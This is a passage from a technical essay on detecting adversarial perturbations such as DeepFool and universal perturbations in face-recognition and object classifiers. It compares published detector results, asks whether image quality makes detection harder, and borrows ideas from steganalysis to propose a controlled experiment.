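The table covers only visible distortions, so it does not directly test quality scores on DeepFool or universal perturbations. The noise has an RMS roughly 90 times that of a typical DeepFool perturbation for an object classifier. A quality score that cannot reliably detect the noise is unlikely to detect DeepFool perturbations.

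### Why a fixed pattern is easier to detect

Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Are image-agnostic universal adversarial perturbations for face recognition difficult to detect?* that they are not. Their detector uses the pixel values directly, without a face network. It applies principal component analysis (PCA), which describes each image by its position along the directions in which a set of images varies most, and gives these positions to an SVM. From tests on several databases and networks, they concluded that universal perturbations do not require complex detectors and that simpler ones can have lower error rates.

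All four of the paper's authors also worked on the detector based on layer responses, so this evidence against the idea that universal perturbations are hard to detect comes from the same group. Agarwal and colleagues also propose reporting separate error rates for perturbed and clean images, and their average. Reporting these rates shows when a detector catches every attack only because it flags nearly every image.

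A universal perturbation is easier to learn because the same pattern appears in every perturbed image. Suppose the pattern adds (5, −5, 5, −5) to four neighbouring pixels. A detector can calculate

first − second + third − fourth

For a patch of skin with values (120, 121, 119, 120), this gives −2. The pattern changes the patch to (125, 116, 124, 115), which gives 18. The pattern raises the result by 20 for any patch. If clean patches are smooth enough to give results near zero, the detector can use a threshold of 10.

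A perturbation that changes with the image, as DeepFool's does, might add (5, 5, −5, −5) to one patch and (−5, 5, 5, −5) to another. Both changes are the same size as the fixed pattern, but neither affects the result of the calculation. A different formula would detect one of them, but no single formula of this kind works well for perturbations that keep changing direction.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be in a full image. Adding a universal pattern of length 2,000 to half the training images shifts that half by 2,000 in one direction, so the pattern alone gives the whole set a standard deviation of about 1,000 along that direction. If the PCA uses these images, it will probably keep that direction. DeepFool perturbations have a length of only about 100, so they could add a standard deviation of at most about 50, even if they all pointed the same way. Their singular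 values showed that they share some directions between images, but they are much less alike than copies of one pattern.

Goswami and colleagues' detector makes little use of this advantage because its 20 distances do not preserve the pattern. Its modest results on universal perturbations that were absent from training therefore do not show that universal perturbations are hard to detect in general.

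### Detecting universal patterns absent from training

An attacker could respond to a detector that has memorized one pattern by computing another. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this case on three object classifiers. They placed a second network, called a rectifier, in front of the classifier and trained it to change perturbed images so that the classifier gave them their original labels. The detector then works as follows:

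1. Subtract the rectifier's output from the image it received. This removes much of the photograph and leaves mainly what the rectifier changed.
2. Convert the difference to greyscale and apply the DCT.
3. Take the logarithm of the size of each wave.
4. Give these values to an SVM.

For each classifier, Akhtar and colleagues used the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to compute 25 patterns with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and 25 with an ℓ∞ norm of 10. Every pattern had a fooling rate of at least 80%. They limited the dot product between patterns of the same type to 0.15, which made the patterns nearly perpendicular. They used 20 patterns of each type for training and five for testing. They also combined the training patterns in random proportions to make synthetic ones, bringing the total to 250 training patterns of each type.

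The test used 10,000 new images, about half of them with one of the five reserved patterns.

| Classifier | ℓ2 patterns, trained on ℓ2 | ℓ2 patterns, trained on ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ patterns, trained on ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ patterns, trained on ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 94.6% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 81.3% |
| CaffeNet | 98.1% | 84.2% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| VGG-F | 92.5% | 92.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% |

*Detection accuracy on patterns absent from training.*

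These accuracies are far above chance, even though the test patterns were almost perpendicular to the training patterns. The detector must therefore have learned features that universal patterns share. The design suggests that these features might be the mix of coarse and fine waves in the difference, which the DCT measures. Two patterns can have similar mixes even when their individual pixel values are unrelated. This would also fit the observation that different universal patterns for GoogLeNet looked alike.

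Detection was less reliable in two of the six cases where the training and test patterns used different types of norm. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the 81.3% result for GoogLeNet to the smaller ℓ2 norm of its ℓ∞ patterns, which averaged about 2,400, compared with about 2,850 for the other two networks. That may be part of the reason, but 2,400 is still greater than the ℓ2 norm of the patterns used to train that detector, which was 2,000, so the shape of the patterns probably matters too.

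The "new attack" in this test is also narrower than the one in the face experiments. All the patterns came from the same algorithm and targeted the same classifier, whereas Goswami and colleagues left an entire kind of attack out of training. Akhtar and colleagues also tested the rectifier, alone and combined with the detector, on patterns built for a different classifier from the one used in training. The combined system kept between 74% and 95% of the target classifier's accuracy on clean images, but this range does not show how well the detector worked by itself.

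In the main tests, the combined system kept up to 97.5% of the accuracy on clean images. The conference version, *Defense Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Akhtar, Liu and Mian, 2018), gives a maximum of 96.4%, so the detection rates may also differ slightly between versions.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend keeping the rectifier secret, because an attacker who has it can compute gradients through both it and the classifier. They argue that the stronger perturbations needed to defeat both would be easier to detect. In general, a detector's accuracy against attackers who are unaware of it does not carry over to attackers who know how it works.

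### Detectors of DeepFool on other images

DeepFool's perturbations have no fixed pattern, but detectors can use the way the attacked network responds to the perturbed images. Pertigkiozoglou and Maragos tested this on MNIST digits. They took each image's features from near the end of the network and adjusted them to be more like those of similar images. They also retrained the final layer on clean and adversarial examples with their correct labels. The detector flags an image as adversarial if the retrained layer and the original network label it differently.

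On 2,000 clean and 2,000 DeepFool images, the best version of the detector caught 84.4% of the attacks, and 93.2% of the images it flagged were adversarial, for an overall accuracy of about 89%. It caught only 67.1% of the images from the basic iterative method, which repeats small gradient-sign steps. DeepFool was therefore easier to detect than this cruder method, even though it is designed to find near-minimal perturbations.

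*From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy with a detector called TRAIT. TRAIT uses copies of the network saved after each round of training, which developers usually discard. It treats the final network's label as correct and calculates how far each earlier copy's output is from that label.

Suppose the final network labels an image "dog". The loss for an earlier copy is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives "dog", so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. The losses from about 100 copies form a curve. TRAIT compresses the curve, breaks it down into frequencies and checks whether the result falls within the range it has learned from clean images. It needs no adversarial examples for training.

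With the detector set to reject 1% of clean images, Gao and colleagues measured these detection rates for DeepFool:

| Images | Network | DeepFool images detected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 99.3% |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 | 99.5% |

STL-10 is a collection of object photographs, each 96 by 96 pixels. As on MNIST, DeepFool was not the hardest attack to detect. Projected gradient descent with an ℓ∞ limit of 16 grey levels was detected less often, at rates between 96.3% and 98.3%, even though it changed the images much more. This may be partly because DeepFool's wrong label beats the original label only narrowly, so an earlier copy of the network could easily predict another class. A detector that checks how stable the network's prediction is can therefore easily catch perturbations too faint for a person to see.

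Gao and colleagues generated the attacks with the ART library, whose version of DeepFool was less effective than Foolbox's on the undefended network in the AttackBench comparison. A better implementation might have produced images that were harder to detect.

They also tested TRAIT on a network that estimates a person's age from a 224-by-224-pixel face image. They attacked 1,200 photographs with four methods, including DeepFool, and allowed the estimated age to change by at most four years. TRAIT detected at least 96% of the attacked images from each method while rejecting 1% of clean ones.

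The TRAIT results show that DeepFool can be detected on faces without training on attacks, despite the near-chance results on MEDS and PaSC. But Gao and colleagues computed the perturbations for the network they were protecting, and their clean training images came from the same collection as the test images. Goswami and colleagues ran a harder test, with perturbations transferred from another kind of network and unfamiliar databases. TRAIT also requires copies of the network saved during training, so someone who has downloaded only a finished network such as VGG-Face would have to train a new one to use TRAIT.

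## Whether high image quality makes detection harder

Goswami and colleagues found that their detector beat its rivals by only about 3 percentage points for DeepFool on MEDS, compared with at least 11 in the other cases. They believe this is because MEDS has better images than PaSC, and because DeepFool and universal perturbations hardly affect verification on MEDS. They infer that perturbed images are harder to tell from clean ones on MEDS for all three detectors.

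The premise about verification holds for DeepFool. At 1% FAR, VGG-Face's GAR on MEDS was slightly higher with the attack than without it. At the equal error rate, a more lenient threshold, Goswami and colleagues report that the attack lowered GAR from 93.3% to 93.2% on MEDS and from 84.8% to 79.8% on PaSC. These figures don't establish whether a harmless perturbation must also be hard to detect, or whether image quality explains either result.

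### From a small effect on matching to a weak signal

The detector measures how far the responses in each layer of the face network are from those for an average clean face. If a perturbation barely changes the match scores, it has probably barely changed the embedding, and perhaps the earlier layers too. The distances for the perturbed face would then be almost the same as for the clean one, so the classifier would have little basis for telling them apart.

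How easily a perturbation can be detected also depends on how much clean faces vary. Suppose a perturbation raises a layer's distance by 2 on poor photographs, where the distances for clean faces have a standard deviation of 4. On good photographs it raises the distance by only 1, but clean faces resemble one another more and the standard deviation is also 1. If the distances follow bell curves, the best threshold classifies about 60% of the poor photographs correctly and 69% of the good ones, so detection is easier on the good photographs even though the distance increases by half as much.

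The match score also depends only on the final embedding, while the VGG-Face detector uses 20 layers. A perturbation could disturb the early layers but mostly fade before it reaches the embedding. It would then be harmless to verification but still leave a signal for the detector.

How much a visible distortion harms face recognition can be only loosely related to how easily it is detected. On MEDS, the bar over the eyes lowered VGG-Face's GAR by 49 points and grid lines lowered it by 10, but the detector's accuracy was 86.0% for the bar and 84.4% for the grid. A beard-shaped mask lowered the GAR by only 12 points and had the highest detection accuracy, at 86.8%. These are all large changes to the image, so the two might be more closely related for faint ones.

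### What the results on MEDS and PaSC show

The new detector's narrow lead on DeepFool fits the claim, but the lead could be narrow because the new detector did worse on MEDS or because the other two did better. Lower accuracy for all three detectors would support the claim more directly.

Other attacks in the same experiment fit this explanation less well. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack and EAD are also designed to find small perturbations, and Goswami and colleagues class both as nearly imperceptible. If high-quality photographs made faint perturbations hard to detect, the lead should have narrowed for these attacks too, but it stayed at 11 points or more, as it did for universal perturbations, which the explanation explicitly covers.

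The visible distortions allow a fuller comparison, because the published accuracies are exact:

| Detector | Average on MEDS | Average on PaSC | Distortions with higher accuracy on MEDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New detector, VGG-Face | 85.4% | 99.8% | 0 of 5 |
| New detector, LightCNN | 87.7% | 88.9% | 3 of 5 |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 76.8% | 84.2% | 1 of 5 |
| Adaptive noise reduction | 76.7% | 84.0% | 1 of 5 |
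| BIQI | 64.4% | 52.1% | 5 of 5 |
| Face-specific quality | 58.7% | 55.3% | 4 of 5 |

*Averages of the published accuracies for five visible distortions, all included in training. SSEQ is left out because most of its scores were below chance.*

With VGG-Face, detection of these distortions was clearly worse on MEDS. They are neither faint nor harmless, so the explanation given for DeepFool cannot apply to them. Something else about MEDS must have made them harder to detect, and it may also have made DeepFool harder to detect.

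With LightCNN, the difference almost disappears, and what remains comes entirely from grid lines. Without them, the average on MEDS rises to 92.5%, compared with 88.8% on PaSC. Grid lines may be a special case because they are one pixel wide and fade when a program shrinks a large face to fit the network. The two detectors that rely only on quality scores did better on MEDS, though neither was good. If a property of the photographs made every kind of detection harder, the results should not be this mixed.

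Goswami and colleagues also attribute the difficulty of detection on MEDS to its extreme lighting, which is a quality defect. They therefore attribute the difficulty both to the high quality of the images and to the poor quality of some of them. Both explanations can be true if "quality" means sharpness in the first and lighting in the second, but they predict different errors. Barely noticeable perturbations should cause missed attacks, while harsh lighting should cause false alarms.

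The accuracies in the table don't distinguish between these mistakes. Goswami and colleagues measured them at the equal error rate, so an accuracy of 85% means that the detector misses 15% of perturbed images and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones, whatever causes the errors. Measuring the miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate would be more informative.

The test on unfamiliar attacks is evidence against the claim for DeepFool. When training did not include DeepFool, the new detector did somewhat better than guessing on MEDS but no better on PaSC. DeepFool did not harm verification on MEDS but cut the GAR on PaSC almost in half, so the more harmful perturbation was, if anything, harder to detect. Detection accuracy was also higher on MEDS for the visible distortions but lower for the three other attacks, so this test does not support a general advantage for either database.

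### The same photographs at two sizes

MBGC comes closer to a controlled comparison because its two versions contain the same photographs at different file sizes, 8 KB and 20 KB. Goswami and colleagues present the detection results for both versions as bar charts and report that their detector outperformed its rivals on both when the attack was absent from training, as it had on MEDS and PaSC. They do not say that detection was harder on the 20 KB version, and they do not use MBGC to test their explanation for MEDS.

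Their verification figures for the two versions are exact:

| Network | Version | Clean | Distorted | Loss in points | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 8 KB | 51.8% | 44.1% | 7.7 | 49.5% |
| VGG-Face | 20 KB | 52.7% | 44.3% | 8.4 | 50.3% |
| LightCNN | 8 KB | 86.9% | 75.4% | 11.5 | 86.2% |
| LightCNN | 20 KB | 88.5% | 75.9% | 12.6 | 86.4% |

*GAR at 1% FAR on MBGC.*

Both networks' performance dropped slightly more on the higher-quality version. The differences are only about one point, so they do not show that higher quality makes distortions more harmful. They also give no sign that higher quality protects against distortions, which Goswami and colleagues inferred from MEDS.

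The scores after repair are indirect evidence about detection, because the system repairs only the images its detector flags. If the detector had missed many more distorted images in the 20 KB version, the repair should have recovered less of the loss there. With VGG-Face, it recovered about 70% of the loss in both versions. With LightCNN, it recovered 94% in the 8 KB version and 83% in the 20 KB version, which is consistent with the claim that higher quality makes detection harder. But the repair itself may also work differently at the two sizes.

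The two versions are too similar to show much about whether image quality affects detection. The clean GAR differs between them by 0.9 points for VGG-Face and 1.6 for LightCNN, while LightCNN's clean GAR differs by 29 points between MEDS and PaSC. The versions also differ in both size and compression, so any difference in results could come from either. The larger version has 120 pixels between the eyes instead of 90, which gives it 1.8 times as many pixels if the framing is the same. It has 2.5 times as many bytes, so it stores about 1.4 times as much data per pixel.

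### Why a cleaner image could make detection easier

A detector that examines the pixels directly has to separate the perturbation from the natural variation in the photograph. There is a simple argument that high image quality should make this easier.

Suppose a photograph shows only a flat grey wall, and the camera adds independent noise to each colour value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 grey level, its variance is 1. A DeepFool perturbation with an RMS change of 0.3 grey levels adds about 0.09 to the variance, an increase of 9%. If the standard deviation is 5, the variance is 25, and the same perturbation raises it by only 0.36%.

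Random variation alone changes the measured variance by about √(2/150,528), or 0.36%. The perturbation raises the variance by 25 times that percentage in the clean photograph, but by no more than that percentage in the noisy one. A universal perturbation with an RMS change of 5.2 grey levels would be easy to detect in both, since it raises the variance from 1 to 28 in the clean photograph and from 25 to 52 in the noisy one.

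The calculation assumes that the photograph's noise level before the attack is known. If clean photographs from the same camera differ in variance by 10%, a 9% rise does not show that a photograph was attacked. Real photographs also contain faces, hair and clothing, whose pixel values vary far more than a wall's. A detector first has to remove this content, usually by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and examining the errors.

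### What research on hidden messages adds

Steganography hides a message in a photograph, often by making tiny changes to its pixels. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages, and its researchers have studied for years how the original image, called the cover, affects detection. Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial examples as a kind of accidental steganography.

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, applied an early steganalysis method to adversarial images. It predicts a pixel by adding half of each of the four values beside, above and below it, and subtracting a quarter of each of the four diagonal ones. In a patch where every value is 120, the prediction is 240 − 120 = 120. If an attack has raised the middle pixel to 125, the error is 5. The method averages these errors over the image, with weights proportional to

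1 / (5 + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the neighbouring pixels. In smooth skin with a variance of 1, the weight is 1/6. In hair with a variance of 625, it is 1/630, so the same change counts 105 times as much in the skin.

Schöttle and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits attacked with projected gradient descent, and set the threshold above the highest value for any of 50,000 clean training images. The detector never flagged a clean digit. It caught none of the attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 13 grey levels, 53% at about 26, 98% at 38 and all of them at 51. The usual limit for a universal perturbation is 10 grey levels, which is smaller than any of these. The method might work better on photographs, which have many more pixels to average over than a digit's 784, but their texture and noise would also make prediction harder. The experiment varied the size of the attack but not the image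 quality, so only the weights are relevant to quality.

Later detectors combine many such measurements. *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (2018) reports that enhanced steganalysis features accurately detect several attacks, including the Carlini and Wagner attack, whose aim is similar to DeepFool's.

Adversarial perturbations may be easier to detect than equally large changes made to hide a message. Schöttle and colleagues explain that modern steganography alters pixels where a change is least suspicious. DeepFool changes the pixels that most affect the class scores, regardless of how suspicious those changes are.

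For the effect of noise, the clearest figures come from Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2022), in *Using Set Covering to Generate Databases for Holistic Steganalysis*. They took 1,115 raw photographs from one camera model, all shot at high ISO settings, which amplify the signal from the sensor and produce noisy images. They processed the photographs in 243 ways, hid messages in the results and trained a separate detector for each. Two of the processing methods differed only in how strongly they removed noise:

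| Trained on | Error without denoising | Error with heavy denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Images without denoising | 5% | 77% |
| Heavily denoised images | 48% | 0.18% |

When training and test images matched, the error was almost 28 times lower on the denoised photographs. This supports the opposite prediction, that detection is easier in cleaner images, and the comparison is well controlled because the camera and its settings were the same. However, the test used hidden messages, not adversarial perturbations, and the researchers made the messages unusually long so that most detectors would have something to learn.

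A detector trained on noisy images was wrong 77% of the time on clean ones, which is far worse than guessing. Steganalysts call this problem cover-source mismatch. The detector has learned what normal noise looks like in one kind of photograph and applies that standard to another. Abecidan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that differences in noise usually cause more of the mismatch than differences in subject matter.

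Goswami and colleagues trained all of their detectors on Multi-PIE and tested them on other databases, so every result on MEDS and PaSC could partly reflect differences between the databases. A detector might do better on one set because its photographs look more like those in Multi-PIE, regardless of their quality. This mismatch can also push accuracy below 50% without any error in the code, and the two rival detectors did score below 50% on unfamiliar attacks. Mismatch can't fully explain those scores, though, because the rivals did well on the same databases when the attacks were familiar.

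Camera noise may affect detection less than how the picture is later processed and compressed. *Steganalysis into the Wild*, by Giboulot, Cogranne and Bas, found that the ISO setting and sensor model had only a minor effect on detection, while processing and the tables that control JPEG compression could raise or lower it dramatically. This is compatible with the denoising result, since processing determines how much sensor noise remains in the file.

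Changes to an image can also be disguised as camera noise. *Natural Steganography* (2016) describes a way to hide a message in changes that imitate the noise of a higher ISO setting. In a later version for JPEG files, *Natural Steganography in JPEG Domain with a Linear Development Pipeline* (2020), the detector had to distinguish real ISO 200 photographs from ISO 100 photographs carrying such a message. The amount of noise alone would not separate the two. DeepFool and universal perturbations do not imitate camera noise, so their structure may reveal them even when their strength would not.

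### Separating the kinds of quality

"High quality" can refer to several properties that vary independently. *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) lists causes of variation between cover images, including sensor type and quality, ISO, exposure, lighting, scene uniformity, later processing and compression. In face recognition, pose is another source of variation. The arguments so far suggest that these properties would affect the two main types of detector differently.

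| Improvement in quality | Detector that uses pixels | Detector that uses the network's responses |
|---|---|---|
| More pixels across the face | Easier, with more values to average | Harder if shrinking the image weakens the perturbation |
| Sharper focus | Harder, because texture hides changes | Unclear |
| Less JPEG compression before the attack | Harder, because more natural detail remains | Probably little effect |
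| Less sensor noise | Easier | Perhaps slightly easier |
| More even lighting | Perhaps slightly easier | Easier, with fewer false alarms |
| More frontal pose | Little effect | Easier, because the face is closer to the average |

*Expected effect on detecting a perturbation of fixed size. These are predictions, not measurements.*

A poor, heavily compressed original would make a perturbation easier to detect if the attacker saved the altered image without compressing it again. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the strength of each wave to a multiple of a fixed step. Strong compression uses large steps. Adding a perturbation leaves many wave strengths between the permitted multiples, which is a clear sign of tampering. If the image is compressed again after the attack, the rounding can erase part of the perturbation.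 Some of the defences that Goswami and colleagues review use JPEG compression for this purpose.

The effect of resolution also depends on whether the system shrinks the photograph before or after the attack. If shrinking a large photograph after the attack weakens the perturbation, a detector based on the network's responses has less to detect, and verification performance drops less, as Goswami and colleagues supposed for MEDS. This is the most plausible explanation for their claim, and it fits their experiment with shrunken photographs. But a detector that examines the pixels of the full-size file would still have the whole perturbation to detect.

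Pose can explain little of the difference between MEDS and PaSC, because the tests used frontal photographs from both.

Goswami and colleagues expect better images to make detection easier with a method proposed by Xu and colleagues. The method compares the features a network computes for an image with those for a smoothed copy or one with fewer colours. In their review of earlier work, Goswami and colleagues call it effective for high-resolution images with a lot of detail, but doubt that it would work on low-resolution cropped faces.

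### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would use the same faces throughout and change one property at a time:

1. Photograph several hundred people repeatedly with one camera, changing only the ISO setting, the distance, the focus or the lighting. For compression, save one photograph at several settings.
2. Compute the perturbations on the face network under test, and add them to every version at the same ℓ2 norm.
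3. Run DeepFool again on each version without fixing the norm, shorten the result with a line search, and record its length.
4. Save all the images with 8 bits per value.
5. Train pixel detectors and response detectors on each level of quality, and test each one on every level, using different people for training and testing.
6. Set each detector to flag 1% of clean images, and measure the share of perturbed images it catches.

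To lower the resolution, changing the distance to the camera is better than shrinking the files. *Cross-Quality LFW* (2021), a face database with a wide range of image quality, cites several studies in which real low-resolution images differed from artificially reduced ones. Both pictures in a verification pair should also have the same resolution. *Susceptibility to Image Resolution in Face Recognition and Training Strategies* (2021) found that accuracy falls further when only one picture is sharp, and this drop could be mistaken for an effect of the attack.

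Such a test would not need to be very large. With 2,000 perturbed images at each level and a detection rate near 80%, the standard error of the difference between two levels would be about 1.3 points if the images were independent. The standard error would be somewhat larger if the images included several photographs of each person, but a difference of 5 points should still be clear.

Steps 2 and 3 separate two possible causes. If response detectors catch fewer perturbations of equal length on the better images, and the layers' responses also change less, Goswami and colleagues are right about which property changed. If the difference appears only when DeepFool is rerun on each version, the cause is the length or shape of the perturbation. The length could count against their claim. When the network favors its top class by a wider margin on a sharp portrait, DeepFool needs a longer perturbation,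 which should be easier to detect.

Step 5 tests the explanation from steganalysis. If the detectors work equally well at every quality level they were trained on and fail only at levels they weren't, then the difference between MEDS and PaSC probably depends more on how closely each resembles Multi-PIE than on image quality.
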